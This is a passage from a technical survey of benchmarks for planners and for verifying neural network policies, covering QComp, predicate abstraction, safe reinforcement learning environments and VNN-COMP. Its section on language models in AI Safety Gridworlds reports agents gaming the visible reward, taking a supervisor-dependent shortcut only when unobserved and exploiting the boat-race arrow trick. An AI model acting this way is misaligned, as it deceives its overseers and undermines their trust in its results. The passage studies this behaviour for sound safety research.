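For many years organizers chose instance sizes by hand. *Automatic Instance Generation for Classical Planning* (Álvaro Torralba, Jendrik Seipp and Silvan Sievers, 2021) examined the accumulated instances and found duplicates, unsolvable tasks and modelling errors. The biggest problem was that the tasks in many domains covered only a narrow range of difficulty. A domain cannot separate good planners from bad ones if every planner solves nearly all of its tasks, or hardly any.

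The Autoscale tool chooses the task generator's parameters automatically. Each candidate series of tasks has a starting value and a growth rate for each parameter. Autoscale runs existing planners on tasks from the series and searches for growth rates at which the running time rises smoothly, from tasks that a simple planner solves quickly to tasks that the best planners cannot solve. It then combines good series into a fixed set of tasks for each domain.

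Calibrating tasks against existing planners measures difficulty directly, which counting states does not. But the ratings depend on the planners used, so a planner based on a new idea may easily solve tasks rated hard and struggle with some rated easy. Calibration would be harder still for learned policies. In the Racetrack experiments, the verifier's running time depended on how well the policy drove, so a series of tasks with smoothly increasing difficulty would have to control for the quality of training as well as the size of the task.

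In the learning track of the 2023 competition, participants' programs learned from a set of training tasks in each of ten domains and then had to solve new ones, which the organizers grouped into easy, medium and hard. In Blocksworld, where a robot hand restacks blocks, training tasks had up to 29 blocks and test tasks up to 500. Training on small tasks and testing on larger ones is useful for verification benchmarks too. If one policy works at every size, a designer can raise the size without retraining, which would remove the main confounder of the Racetrack study. This requires a network that accepts a variable number of objects, unlike the Racetrack networks.

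The probabilistic track of the same competition moved towards more realistic domains, including reservoirs, power generation and the heating of buildings. Many of these domains had continuous quantities. The organizers scored planners by the reward they collected in simulation. These scores rank planners on a task but don't show how far the best planner is from the optimum.

### Randomness that makes no difference

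The first probabilistic planning competition, in 2004, produced an embarrassing result. The winner was FF-Replan, a planner that ignored the probabilities. Sungwook Yoon, Alan Fern and Robert Givan described it in *FF-Replan* (2007). It works as follows:

1. It turns the random problem into a deterministic one. One method keeps only the most likely outcome of each action. Another treats every possible outcome as a separate action that the planner can choose freely.
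2. It passes the result to FF, an ordinary planner, and follows the plan.
3. If something unexpected happens, it makes a new plan from the current situation.

FF-Replan also did best on the domains of the 2006 competition, where it was not an official entry.

*Probabilistic Planning vs Replanning* (2007), by Iain Little and Sylvie Thiébaux, explains why FF-Replan can choose a worse plan by ignoring probabilities. In one example, a person is stuck on a roof because the ladder has fallen down. The person can climb down without it, with a 40% chance of a fatal fall, or call for help and wait for someone to put the ladder back. FF-Replan picks the direct climb because that plan is shorter. A planner that takes the probabilities into account calls for help and always succeeds.

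Now suppose that a failed climb merely leaves the person on the roof. The file still contains the same 40%, but FF-Replan simply tries again, on average fewer than two times in total, and always gets down. Randomness no longer affects whether the goal is reached. Little and Thiébaux concluded that it matters when a bad outcome can lead to a dead end, a situation from which the goal is out of reach, and a different choice could have avoided that risk. Many competition problems did not meet this condition. (If the score counts the number of steps, probabilities can matter without any dead ends.)

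A benchmark can include a feature without testing it. Designers can detect this by running a baseline that ignores the feature. For example, if a planner that ignores noise does as well as one that models it, the noise adds nothing to the test. For a fixed policy, designers can compute the property with the feature on and off and compare the results. Racetrack passes an informal version of this check because a failed acceleration near a wall can cause a crash that slower driving would have avoided.

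### The Quantitative Verification Benchmark Set

Probabilistic model checkers use parameters in much the same way as planning generators do. (Other model checkers do too. The Model Checking Contest's *Results for the MCC 2026* describes models whose parameter values set the size of the state space.) For years the standard collection was the PRISM Benchmark Suite, which had 24 models and was used in over 60 papers. But most of these models worked best with the original method of PRISM, the tool they came with, so tools that used other methods were at a disadvantage.

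Hartmanns and colleagues compiled a wider selection, the Quantitative Verification Benchmark Set. As first published, it had 72 models from six modelling languages, including all 24 from the older suite and ten from the 2006 and 2008 probabilistic planning competitions. Every model is available in JANI, but the set also keeps the original files because translation can destroy structure that a specialised tool could exploit. One example is the structure of a fault tree, which shows how component failures combine to cause a system to fail.

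The collection has 589 proposed parameter settings and lists state counts for 384 of them. About a third of these have at most 10,000 states, and 28 have more than ten million. Only six of those 28 are MDPs, so the largest Racetrack map, with almost 150 million states, would have been among the biggest MDPs in the collection.

The set also includes the computed value, running time and memory use of tools on each model, along with the tool version, settings and hardware. Developers can compare a new tool with older ones without installing them all, and can notice when an update makes their own tool slower. Comparisons across machines are still rough because the web interface can adjust times for processor speed, but not for other factors such as memory bandwidth.

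### Why QComp has no winner

The set supplied all the problems for QComp, a competition for tools that analyse probabilistic models. *The 2019 Comparison of Tools for the Analysis of Quantitative Formal Models* (Hahn, Hartmanns and colleagues) describes the first edition, which had nine tools and 100 instances. An instance consisted of a model, values for its parameters and a property. Every participant submitted a wish list of instances, and the organizers favoured those that several participants had requested. Each tool was therefore tested on some problems that suited it and others that its competitors had proposed.

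The organizers declined to publish a ranking, partly because they wanted to build a community around common formats. Their results also show how misleading a ranking would have been. The tools did not all support the same problems: the fault tree simulator DFTRES could check only ten of the 100 instances. Probabilistic Fast Downward, a planner, supported nine and was the fastest on six of them. (It uses the second of FF-Replan's simplifications for a safer purpose. If the goal is out of reach even when the planner can choose every outcome, the state is certainly a dead end.)

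Even among general-purpose tools on identical instances, the order depended on who chose the settings. Four model checkers supported the same 43 instances, and each ran once with default settings and once with settings that its developers had tuned for each instance:

| Tool | Solved with default settings | Solved with tuned settings |
|---|---|---|
| ePMC | 28 | 28 |
| mcsta | 31 | 31 |
| PRISM | 39 | 41 |
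| Storm | 37 | 43 |

PRISM leads in the first column and Storm in the second. The developers found the best settings for both tools by trying every available engine in advance. Ordinary users can't be expected to do this, so the first column is probably closer to what a new user would experience.

Deciding which answers were correct was also difficult. The organizers computed a reference value for each instance, using the most trustworthy method that could handle it, and invited participants to refute these values. Only one turned out to be wrong, because of an error in translating the model. Tools' answers then had to be within 0.1% of the reference values.

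That rule still favoured some unsound tools. The usual algorithm, value iteration, starts with a value of zero for each state and repeatedly recalculates it from the values of the possible next states. Many tools stop when a round changes the values by less than a small fraction α of their size. Suppose a car waits at a junction. In each step it stays there with probability 0.9999, reaches the goal with probability 0.00005 and crashes with probability 0.00005. Its chance of eventually crashing is 0.5, but the calculated value rises so slowly that a tool can stop long before reaching it. With α = 0.001, the tool stops at about 0.045. With α = 0.000001, the setting the participants agreed on, it stops at about 0.495, which is still outside the permitted error.

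Sound methods also calculate an upper bound and stop only when the two bounds are close, which usually takes longer. In *On Correctness, Precision, and Performance in Quantitative Verification*, the report on the 2020 edition, Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues acknowledge that the earlier rules had in effect penalised tools for guaranteeing correct results. The 2020 edition drew on a benchmark set that had grown to 78 models and compared tools in separate tracks according to the strength of their guarantee. All nine tools entered the track that accepts results without any guarantee. Four entered the track that requires a guaranteed relative error of at most one in a million, and only Storm entered the track for exact results.

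*Tools at the Frontiers of Quantitative Verification* (Andriushchenko, Bork and colleagues, 2024) describes the 2023 edition, which shifted from basic problems to newer ones. It covered 19 tools in ten categories, again without a winner, and only six of the categories included experiments. The category closest to a vehicle with limited sensors concerns partially observable MDPs, in which the decision maker does not see the full state. It had three benchmark instances, compared with 229 in the category for exploring state spaces.

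None of the ten categories involves checking a given neural network. For a QComp instance on an MDP, a tool typically computes the best or worst value that any policy could achieve, so it needs no policy as input. To turn such a model into a test for learned decision makers, a designer has to add a trained network and a property that the network might violate.

### Planning domains with neural policies

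A group at Saarland University expressed several planning domains in JANI, trained networks to act in them, and checked whether any run from a permitted starting state could reach an unsafe one. The first results appeared in 2022 in *Neural Network Action Policy Verification via Predicate Abstraction*, by Vinzent, Steinmetz and Hoffmann. Actions could have several possible outcomes, and the analysis considered all of them regardless of probability.

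The method groups states by predicates, which are yes-or-no statements about a state. For example, if two variables *x* and *y* take integer values from 0 to 5, the predicate *x* ≥ *y* divides the 36 states into a first group where it holds and a second where it doesn't. Suppose an action is available when *x* ≥ *y* and lowers *x* by 1. From *x* = *y* = 1 it leads to *x* = 0 and *y* = 1, so the first group has a transition to the second. But if the network picks this action only when *x* > *y*, then *x* ≥ *y* still holds afterwards, and no such transition exists under this policy.

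Policy predicate abstraction builds a graph of the groups of states that contains only transitions the policy can cause. If no path leads from a starting group to an unsafe group, the policy is safe. If there is such a path, the policy may still be safe, because the path can combine steps from different states in the same group. The tool then needs finer predicates. An advantage is that each check involves a single decision of the network, whereas bounded model checking, which searches for unsafe runs up to a fixed length, needs a copy of the network for every time step.

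The original planning domains contained nothing unsafe, so the researchers had to add it:

| Domain | Unsafe condition | Uncertain outcome in 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | all blocks are on the table | a move can fail, which raises a cost counter for that block |
| 8-puzzle (sliding tiles) | a certain tile is in a forbidden position | a move can fail, which raises a cost counter for that tile |
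| Transport | the truck crosses a bridge with more than one package | none |

They also simplified the networks' task, because training often failed when there were many actions. In the 8-puzzle, the network chooses only a direction instead of a combination of tile and position. The networks had two hidden layers with 16, 32 or 64 neurons each. The Transport instance had ten locations, 15 packages and more than 11.7 million starting states.

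The comparison methods had trouble with these instances. Listing every reachable state exhausted the 4 GB memory limit in all three domains. Bounded model checking found some very short unsafe runs but never got beyond seven steps. Policy predicate abstraction proved all starting states in the Blocksworld instances safe, but the researchers had to supply the predicates by hand, which Mazouni and colleagues consider a significant extra effort for users.

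The result was the opposite on Racetrack, where simple enumeration finished in under a second and the abstraction proved nothing until its predicates distinguished every state. The experiment used a version of the game without the slippery road, because a car can always crash if all its accelerations fail, and with wall checks only at the end of each move. These results therefore can't be compared with the crash probabilities in the previous section, even though both use the Barto-small map.

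### More blocks or more neurons

*Neural Policy Safety Verification via Predicate Abstraction*, by Vinzent, Sharma and Hoffmann, describes a later version of the tool that starts with no predicates and finds its own. When the tool finds an unsafe path between groups, it looks for a real run that follows the path. If the network would select a different action in some state along the way, the tool adds predicates that separate that state from one where the network selects the required action.

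The researchers tested the verifier on 27 combinations of task and network, with a limit of 12 hours each. It proved 14 policies safe, found six unsafe and timed out on seven. They also translated the networks into the input language of nuXmv, an established model checker, and ran six of its methods. None proved any policy safe, but on three of the six unsafe policies, at least one nuXmv method found the violation faster than the verifier did.

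The Blocksworld results let readers compare two parameters and a feature. The table gives the time in seconds for the best-performing version of the tool. "Cost-aware" networks, unlike "cost-ignoring" ones, receive the cost counters as inputs.

| Blocks | Cost-ignoring: 16 neurons | 32 | 64 | Cost-aware: 16 neurons | 32 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 9 | 13 | 82 | 370 | 604 | 25,082 |
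| 6 | 255 | 281 | 5,934 | 2,413 | 1,324 | timeout |
| 8 | 29,156 | timeout | timeout | 169 (unsafe) | timeout | timeout |

For the smallest cost-ignoring networks, going from four blocks to eight raised the time more than 3,000-fold. With four blocks, quadrupling the network's width raised it about tenfold, and cost-aware policies took about 40 to 300 times as long as cost-ignoring ones.

The effect of the cost counters, for example, depends on the policy. A failed move leaves the block where it was and only raises a counter. A network that ignores cost then receives the same input as before and repeats its choice, so failures cannot affect which arrangements of blocks it reaches. A cost-aware network might react to the higher cost by moving a different block. The same uncertain outcomes therefore matter for safety only when the network takes cost into account.

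Each cell of the table comes from a separately trained network, so the confounder from the Racetrack study is present here too. It may explain why, at six blocks, the cost-aware network with 32 neurons was faster to verify than the one with 16. The violations that the tools found were only one to four steps long, so the benchmark is a weak test of how well a tool finds failures that take dozens of decisions to develop, such as a car entering a long bend too fast.

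### Making the randomness matter

*Probabilistic Safety Verification of Neural Policies via Predicate Abstraction* (Vinzent, Hermanns and Hoffmann, 2026) presents the group's latest version, which calculates probabilities, and changes the domains again so that random outcomes directly affect safety. Blocks can now fall onto the table, tiles can slip into a forbidden position, and a truck carrying more than one package can drop one. Little and Thiébaux's analysis supports this kind of change, at least where the policy could have chosen a less risky action.

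The tool computes upper and lower bounds on the highest probability of an unsafe outcome from any permitted starting state, and stops when the bounds are at most 0.05 apart. It reached this precision on 16 of 32 instances within the limits of 12 hours and 4 GB. On the other 16 it still returned bounds, but some were as wide as 0.1 to 1.

The probability of failure was at least 0.95 in ten of the 16 completed instances and at least 0.17 in all of them. The experiments therefore do not show whether the method could confirm a requirement such as a collision probability of at most 0.01, for which its bounds would also have to be much tighter. A benchmark family for testing this needs policies with failure probabilities close to the limit, some just below it and some just above.

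The rule for unavailable actions also had a large effect. In the basic setting, a run ends when the network picks an unavailable action, so a policy can avoid unsafe states by getting stuck. A filter can prevent this by restricting the network to available actions. For four blocks and a cost-ignoring network with 16 neurons per layer, the tool took 18 seconds without the filter to bound the failure probability between 0.37 and 0.41. With the filter, it ran out of time or memory with bounds of 0.41 and 0.65. A policy that can't get stuck has more opportunities to fail and is harder to analyse. The tool did not finish nine of the 13 instances with the filter.

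Finally, the group tried five model checkers from QComp on the same problems: Storm, PRISM, ePMC, PET and the Modest Toolset. These tools do not accept neural networks as input, so the researchers encoded each network as an additional automaton. Some of the tools lack real-valued variables, so for those the researchers had to round the network's values, which can change its decisions. Storm solved one instance in 180 seconds, and the other four tools solved none. The group's own tool solved that instance in less than 80 seconds. As with the compiled planning domains of 2004, the comparison partly measures the encoding. It shows that general model checkers cannot yet handle such instances through a straightforward translation, but a better encoding or built-in support for networks might change the result.

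## Safe reinforcement learning environments

Researchers had to add unsafe conditions to the planning domains in the previous section, whereas designers of safe reinforcement learning environments include them from the start. An environment is a program that repeatedly shows an agent its situation, accepts an action and returns a reward. The environments below also record how safely the agent behaved. Most are not ready-made verification benchmarks, because their designers mostly wanted to compare training methods and few supplied the formal model that a verifier needs.

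### One safety problem per world

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) presents nine worlds from the AI company DeepMind, each on a grid of at most 10 by 10 cells. The agent moves up, down, left or right and loses one point per step. In worlds with a goal cell, reaching it earns 50 points. An episode (one attempt at the task) lasts at most 100 steps.

The agent learns from a visible reward, but the designers judge it by a hidden score that captures what they want. In some environments the reward and the score differ, and in the others they are the same but something else makes the task hard.

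| World | Temptation or difficulty | Wanted behaviour | Hidden score differs from reward? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off switch | A button disables a tile that stops the agent in half of all episodes | Leave the button alone | Yes |
| Side effects | The shortest route pushes a box into a corner for good | Push the box sideways | Yes |
| Absent supervisor | A shortcut costs 30 points, but only if a supervisor is present | Never take the shortcut | Yes |
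| Boat race | Stepping back and forth on one arrow earns as much as driving laps | Drive laps | Yes |
| Tomato watering | A bucket over the agent's head makes all plants look watered | Water the plants | Yes |
| Whisky and gold | Whisky earns 5 points but makes most later moves random | Walk around the whisky | No |
| Lava | The lava shifts by one cell after training | Still reach the goal | No |
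| Friend or foe | A friend, an enemy or chance decides which box holds the reward | Adapt to each | No |
| Island | Water ends the episode | Stay dry, even while learning | No |

Unsafe behavior often earns only slightly more reward than safe behavior. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (Gallego, 2026) gives the scores of individual routes. In the side effects world, the straight route takes five steps and earns a visible reward of 45 points, but it leaves the box in the corner, and a hidden penalty of ten points lowers the true score to 35. The detour takes seven steps, and its visible reward and true score are both 43. An agent that sees only the visible reward will take the straight route because it earns two more points, even though its true score is eight points lower.

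DeepMind's original experiments are now mainly of historical interest. They trained two algorithms that were recent in 2017, A2C and Rainbow, for a million steps per run. Both learned to collect the visible reward but did the wrong thing in the side effects, absent supervisor, boat race and tomato worlds. Leike and colleagues had expected this because neither algorithm can infer a hidden score. After the lava shifted, the two averaged −78.5 and −72.5 points, and some agents ran straight into the lava or bumped into the same wall for the whole episode.

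The worlds separate features well, since each contains one main difficulty. But each also has its own map, so the features are not added to a common base, and no parameter controls size. Comparing a verifier's running times on the off switch and absent supervisor worlds would therefore not show which of the two features is harder to verify.

### Language models in the same worlds

Two 2026 studies used these worlds to test language models. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) gave four models from 2025 the grid as text, the agent's symbol and the available actions, but no goal. Each model played 100 episodes per world, with a limit of 50 steps instead of 100. In the absent supervisor world, all four scored higher on the visible reward than on the hidden score. GPT-5-mini, for example, averaged a visible reward of 28.1 and a hidden score of 13.4.

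Qwen3-235B-Thinking got the best hidden score in the off switch world, 41.3, because of a misunderstanding. Its written reasoning shows that it mistook the tile that stops the agent for an item to collect and walked into it on purpose. A verifier that checks whether the agent ever presses the button would rightly pass this behaviour, but the result gives little reason to expect the same behaviour in a world where the off switch looks different.

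The boat race shows why exact reference values matter. Çağatan and Zhao list approximate maximum scores, inferred from the 2017 work, of 45 for the hidden score and 50 for the visible reward. Qwen3-235B-Thinking had a hidden score of 48.4 and a visible reward of 24.1, so it seems to have beaten the first maximum and reached only half of the second. Under the rules, a boat that drives laps gains one hidden point and loses one visible point per step, and every second step it lands on an arrow worth three visible points. In 50 steps it scores 50 hidden points and 25 × 3 − 50 = 25 visible ones. The model therefore drove almost perfectly, and the listed visible maximum fits episodes of 100 steps.

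Çağatan and Zhao also trained smaller Qwen models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, on the visible reward. Before training, these models scored near the bottom on both measures. After training, the 7- and 14-billion-parameter models stepped back and forth on one arrow in the boat race, which earned a visible reward of about 22 but a hidden score near 0. Çağatan and Zhao attribute this to a lack of exploration, since the models settled on the trick before they had completed a lap. But completing a lap would have made little difference, because laps and the trick earn the same visible reward.

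The absent supervisor environment supports this reading. By Gallego's figures, the shortcut earns 47 visible points and 17 hidden points when the supervisor is absent, while the long way earns 41 of each. An agent that maximises the visible reward takes the shortcut only when unobserved and averages 44 visible and 29 hidden points. The largest trained model reached about 40 visible and 25 hidden points. It was close to the best policy for the visible reward, and better exploration would have brought it closer.

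Gallego added a safety signal instead. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash planned whole routes, received one bit per step that marked dangerous actions, and rewrote their own rules after every three episodes. In the side effects world, both models found the safe detour in the typical run. Without the warnings, they kept taking the straight route, with a typical hidden score of 35. These results come from three final episodes in each of three runs, so they show that an agent can find the detour but not how reliably.

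Verifying such agents exactly would be difficult even in a tiny world. Çağatan and Zhao's models received their last four steps and the current grid as input, so a model could act differently in the same cell. The states of the induced Markov chain would have to include this history, and a checker would need the model's action probabilities in each state.

### A gridworld checked exactly

A small policy that looks only at the current cell is much easier to check. Suppose a robot has to get from Start to Goal in this world:

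| Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Upper left | Upper middle | Upper right |
| Start | Ledge | Goal |
| (wall) | Water | (wall) |

At each step the robot chooses a direction. With probability 0.8 it moves that way, and with probability 0.2 the wind pushes it one cell down instead. If a wall or the edge of the grid is in the way, it stays where it is. Once the robot reaches Water or Goal, it stays there. The MDP has seven states, one for each cell that is not a wall.

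The safety condition is a reachability query: what is the probability of ever reaching Water? Consider a policy that goes up from Start, right along the upper row and down to Goal. If the wind blows the robot onto the Ledge, it goes right. Let *p*(*s*) be the probability of ending in Water from cell *s*. The policy fixes one action per cell, which gives one equation per cell:

- *p*(Ledge) = 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.2
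- *p*(Upper right) = 0, because the choice and the wind both lead to Goal
- *p*(Upper middle) = 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04
- *p*(Upper left) = 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × *p*(Start)
- *p*(Start) = 0.8 × *p*(Upper left) + 0.2 × *p*(Start)

The last equation makes *p*(Start) equal to *p*(Upper left), and the one before it then gives 0.04 for both, so the failure probability is exactly 4%. A policy that goes straight along the Ledge fails with probability 0.2. A third, seemingly cautious policy takes the upper route but climbs back up whenever the robot lands on the Ledge. This raises the failure probability to 1/21, or about 0.048, because the robot has to pass the windy middle column again.

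The robot can avoid all risk by pushing against the left wall at Start forever, so a safety query needs a second query about the task. The probability of reaching Goal is 0.96 for the upper route, the highest any policy can achieve, and 0 for the robot that stays put. DeepMind's hidden score combines safety and task performance. Leike and colleagues note that an agent that does nothing can score lower than one that reaches the goal unsafely.

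Most of DeepMind's worlds would translate the same way. The absent supervisor world needs one extra bit in the state, and the query is the probability that the agent enters the shortcut while the supervisor is away. In the side effects world, the box's position becomes part of the state, which gives at most 100 × 100 = 10,000 combinations. Friend or foe is harder, because the agent cannot see the other player's memory. Somebody would have to write these models first, because Leike and colleagues describe the worlds informally and refer readers to the program code for the precise rules.

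The check is even simpler without wind or other noise. Nasir and Zenati (2025), in *A Dynamical Systems Framework for Reinforcement Learning Safety and Robustness Verification*, treat a policy and its environment as a single rule that turns each state into the next. They simulate runs from random starting points and look for traps, places other than the goal where many runs end up. They found traps in policies with good rewards. On a finite grid, we can find every trap by following the policy from each cell until it reaches the goal or returns to a cell it has visited.

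### Robots, tasks and levels

OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019) moved from grids to simulated robots. Ray, Achiam and Amodei, in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, describe its 27 environments, which combine three robots, three tasks and three levels. Point is a simple robot that turns and drives on a plane, Car has two separately driven wheels, and Doggo has four legs with three controls each. The robot has to reach a goal area, press the right button or push a box to a goal. Level 0 contains nothing unsafe. The higher levels add these elements:

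| Task | Level 1 | Level 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Dangerous areas, plus one fragile vase that carries no penalty | More dangerous areas and more vases, now with a penalty |
| Button | Dangerous areas, moving objects and wrong buttons, all with a penalty | More dangerous areas and moving objects |
| Push | Dangerous areas, plus one pillar that carries no penalty | More dangerous areas and more pillars, now with a penalty |

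Each level changes more than one thing. In the Button task, level 1 switches on three features at once, and level 2 raises two parameters together. In the Goal task, level 2 raises the number of dangerous areas and also starts to penalise contact with vases. If a policy or a tool does worse at level 2, its designer can't tell from the level alone which change was responsible. A benchmark designer could isolate these changes with the construction kit behind the environments, which lets users set the number of each element and decide separately whether contact with it counts as unsafe. For example, a benchmark family could vary only the number of dangerous areas.

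Safety Gym measures task performance and safety separately. The return is the sum of rewards in an episode, and the cost is the number of steps with an unsafe interaction. Ray and colleagues look for the policy with the highest average return among those whose average cost stays within a limit *d*. They also report the average cost per step over the whole of training to account for accidents during learning, but this measure is not useful for verifying a finished policy. The environment rearranges the objects at random at the start of every episode, so a policy cannot succeed by memorising one route.

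*Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) extended the collection with a racing car, a four-legged "ant", speed limits, camera images and tasks for several agents. It also tested 16 algorithms with a cost limit of 25. The table shows three of them on level 1 of the Goal task. Return is relative to PPO, a standard algorithm that ignores cost. Cost is relative to the limit, so a cost above 1 exceeds it. PPO-Lagrangian and TRPO-Lagrangian subtract a penalty for cost and adjust the penalty during training. CPO tries to stay within the limit at every update.

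| Robot | PPO-Lagrangian: return | cost | TRPO-Lagrangian: return | cost | CPO: return | cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point | 0.47 | 1.50 | 0.72 | 0.91 | 0.78 | 1.10 |
| Car | 0.43 | 0.39 | 0.82 | 1.09 | 0.78 | 1.63 |
| Racing car | 0.26 | 0.51 | 1.19 | 0.77 | 1.18 | 2.58 |
| Ant | 0.26 | 0.94 | 0.25 | 0.74 | 0.19 | 0.55 |
| Doggo | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.18 | 0.69 | 0.30 | 0.50 |

PPO-Lagrangian has a perfect cost score on Doggo but almost no return. The robot probably stayed away from both the goals and the dangers, like the one that pushed against the wall at Start. The normalised return doesn't show how far a policy is from the optimum, because nobody knows the optimum for these robots. On the racing car, two of the constrained algorithms even achieved a higher return than PPO.

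Comparisons between publications are even less reliable. When Ji and colleagues ran three implementations of CPO on the Car version of this task, the relative returns were 0.78, 0.94 and 0.46, and the relative costs were 1.63, 2.49 and 1.25. They also adjusted the physical parameters of Point and Car to stop them from oscillating, so robots with the same name move differently in the two collections. A benchmark for verifiers can avoid variation between implementations by publishing trained weights, and changes in robot physics by fixing the simulator version.

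### From measured cost to a guarantee

We cannot repeat the seven-state calculation for Doggo, because its joint angles and speeds are real numbers and we cannot write one equation for each of infinitely many states. MuJoCo, the physics engine used by both collections, computes one next state from one current state and action. A proof must cover every next state that can follow from a whole set of states, including when a foot touches the ground and the forces change abruptly. In principle, a verifier could work these out from the engine's source code, but it would then have to analyse the engine's numerical procedures as well as the network.

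One way around this is to write down simpler equations of motion and verify the policy against those. The proof then covers the equations, and someone must separately show how far the simulator departs from them. *safe-control-gym* (Yuan, Hall et al., 2021) narrows this gap with environments that also provide their equations of motion and safety constraints in symbolic form. Users can inject repeatable disturbances into the controls, the measurements and properties such as the robot's mass. A closed-loop verifier could start from these equations, although it would still need bounds on the disturbances.

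Statistical model checking needs only random runs, so it also works with a simulator. Suppose a fixed policy completes 1,000 independent episodes without an unsafe interaction. If each episode had probability *p* of being unsafe, this would happen with probability (1 − *p*)<sup>1000</sup>, which falls below 0.05 once *p* exceeds about 0.003. So, with 95% confidence, fewer than about 0.3% of episodes are unsafe. With only ten clean episodes, the bound would be about 26%. These bounds hold only for this policy in this simulator, with layouts drawn from the same distribution, and they do not rule out a particular layout in which the robot always crashes.

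The published costs measure something else. If *C* is the number of unsafe steps in an episode, then

P(*C* ≥ 1) ≤ E[*C*]

because every unsafe episode contributes at least one step to the average. An average cost of 0.01 would therefore limit the probability of an unsafe episode to 1%. For an average of 25, the limit used by Ji and colleagues, the formula says nothing. A robot with that average could have 25 unsafe steps in every episode, or 250 in one episode out of ten and none in the rest. The averages also cover several training runs, so they describe a training algorithm and not one policy.

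A simulator is more useful for finding failures than for ruling them out. In *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*, Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026) call the search for a counterexample "falsification" and note that it gives weaker guarantees than formal verification. Even a complete proof would apply only to the simulator. Ji and colleagues caution that results from their environments may transfer only partly to complex real applications.

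### Training on the model that will be checked

MoGym, from the Saarland group, instead starts with a formal model. Gros and colleagues describe it as an integrated toolbox for training and verifying decision-making agents based on such models.

This works because a training program only needs to start an episode, submit an action, and receive the next state and a reward. A formal model such as Racetrack's JANI file already supplies everything except the reward, so once someone has chosen a reward, software can generate the training environment from the model. After training, deep statistical model checking runs the finished policy on the same model. In the windy world above, a robot trained this way would experience the same 20% wind that the calculation assumes.

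A separately written simulator can have slightly different rules from the model used for checking, like the two path rules that make some Racetrack results incomparable. A policy might then fail the check only because it was trained under different rules. However, if the shared file contains a mistake, such as the wrong initial value that Klauck found in one version of Racetrack, the policy trains on the mistake and the checker accepts it. A family built this way therefore still needs independent tests of the model. It also inherits the model's simplifications, and MoGym cannot be used for a robot like Doggo until somebody has written a formal model of it.

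### Tool comparisons for single decisions

A July 2026 survey by Marzari and colleagues shows how far current tools are from checking such systems over time. It divides verification methods into step-wise ones, for open-loop properties, and multi-step ones, for closed-loop properties. Only three entries in its overview of methods are multi-step, and two of those give probabilistic guarantees. The survey also covers a newer problem concerning single decisions, which is to find the inputs for which the policy chooses an unsafe action. Engineers can use the resulting map of the unsafe region for retraining or for a backup controller.

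The survey's first comparison measures how quickly tools check single decisions under sensor noise. Many tools perform similarly on ACAS Xu, a well-known set of aircraft networks, but on policies for reinforcement learning tasks, tools that propagate bounds through the network outperform exact solvers as the number of instances grows. The second comparison covers methods for mapping the unsafe region, and the table gives the share of the region each method found and the time it took. The tasks are aircraft collision avoidance (VCAS), balancing a pole on a cart (CartPole), landing a spacecraft (LunarLander), and returning an aircraft to formation (Dubins rejoin).

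| Task | PREMAP | ε-ProVe | RF-ProVe |
|---|---|---|---|
| VCAS | 90.8% in 12.8 s | 90.5% in 0.65 s | 90.5% in 0.3 s |
| CartPole | 75.5% in 32.4 s | 76.5% in 2 s | 76.8% in 4.5 s |
| LunarLander | 75.1% in 85.4 s | 76.5% in 12.2 s | 75.6% in 59 s |
| Dubins rejoin | 78.7% in 656 s | 85.0% in 260 s | 90.1% in 66 s |

On VCAS, an exact method found the whole region but took 6,352 seconds, about 21,000 times as long as RF-ProVe. PREMAP's maps contained no errors, while the two ProVe methods, which rely on sampling, had error rates of up to 0.5%. The tools' relative speed depends on the task. ε-ProVe was almost five times as fast as RF-ProVe on LunarLander but took four times as long on Dubins rejoin.

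These maps are useful for debugging, but they miss between a tenth and a quarter of the unsafe region, so an input outside the map may still be unsafe. The survey's lead author and co-workers developed both ProVe methods, and the figures come from one of their earlier papers. The policies are all fully connected ReLU networks with a fixed list of actions.

The larger limitation is that every test concerns a single decision, although balancing a pole takes hundreds. Marzari and colleagues report no such comparison for trajectories because no standard benchmarks exist for them. They attribute this to the difficulty of modelling motion, uncertainty and requirements over time. The difficulty varies even among their own four tasks. A few textbook equations describe the cart and the pole, so a formal model of CartPole is easy to write. LunarLander runs on a physics engine, and proving that the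 spacecraft always lands safely requires first modelling its contact with the ground.

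## The network verification competition, VNN-COMP

The International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP) also tests tools on single decisions, but it compares many more tools, under common rules. It has run every year since 2020. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes the latest edition, in which 11 teams entered 13 tools.

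Sasaki, who reports on a sister competition for controllers, describes VNN-COMP as a test of open-loop specifications. Most of its networks classify images or text. Four of the 24 benchmarks in the main track are about controllers: ACAS Xu, cersyve, LSNC-ReLU and LinearizeNN. Together they contain 338 of the track's 3,373 instances. Cersyve and LSNC-ReLU turn a closed-loop question into an open-loop one, so tools that analyse only a single network can attempt it.

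### Two files and a time limit

The network in each instance comes as an ONNX file, a common format for trained networks. The property comes in VNN-LIB, a text format that states the conditions for a counterexample. For the robot with an obstacle straight ahead, the file would confine each sensor reading to a small range and require "forward" to get the highest score. A tool refutes the property by supplying an input that meets all the conditions, and proves it by showing that no such input exists.

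In VNN-COMP, a benchmark is a set of related instances. Its proposer sets a time limit for each instance, and these limits may total at most six hours. That allows six instances with an hour each, or 100 with 3.6 minutes each. ACAS Xu has 186 instances, so each gets only 116 seconds, although the first verifiers took days on some of them. According to the published statistics, two benchmarks exceed the six-hour limit: LinearizeNN, with a total of 15 hours, and ml4acopf, which concerns power grids, with 11.5 hours. Ladner and colleagues do not explain why.

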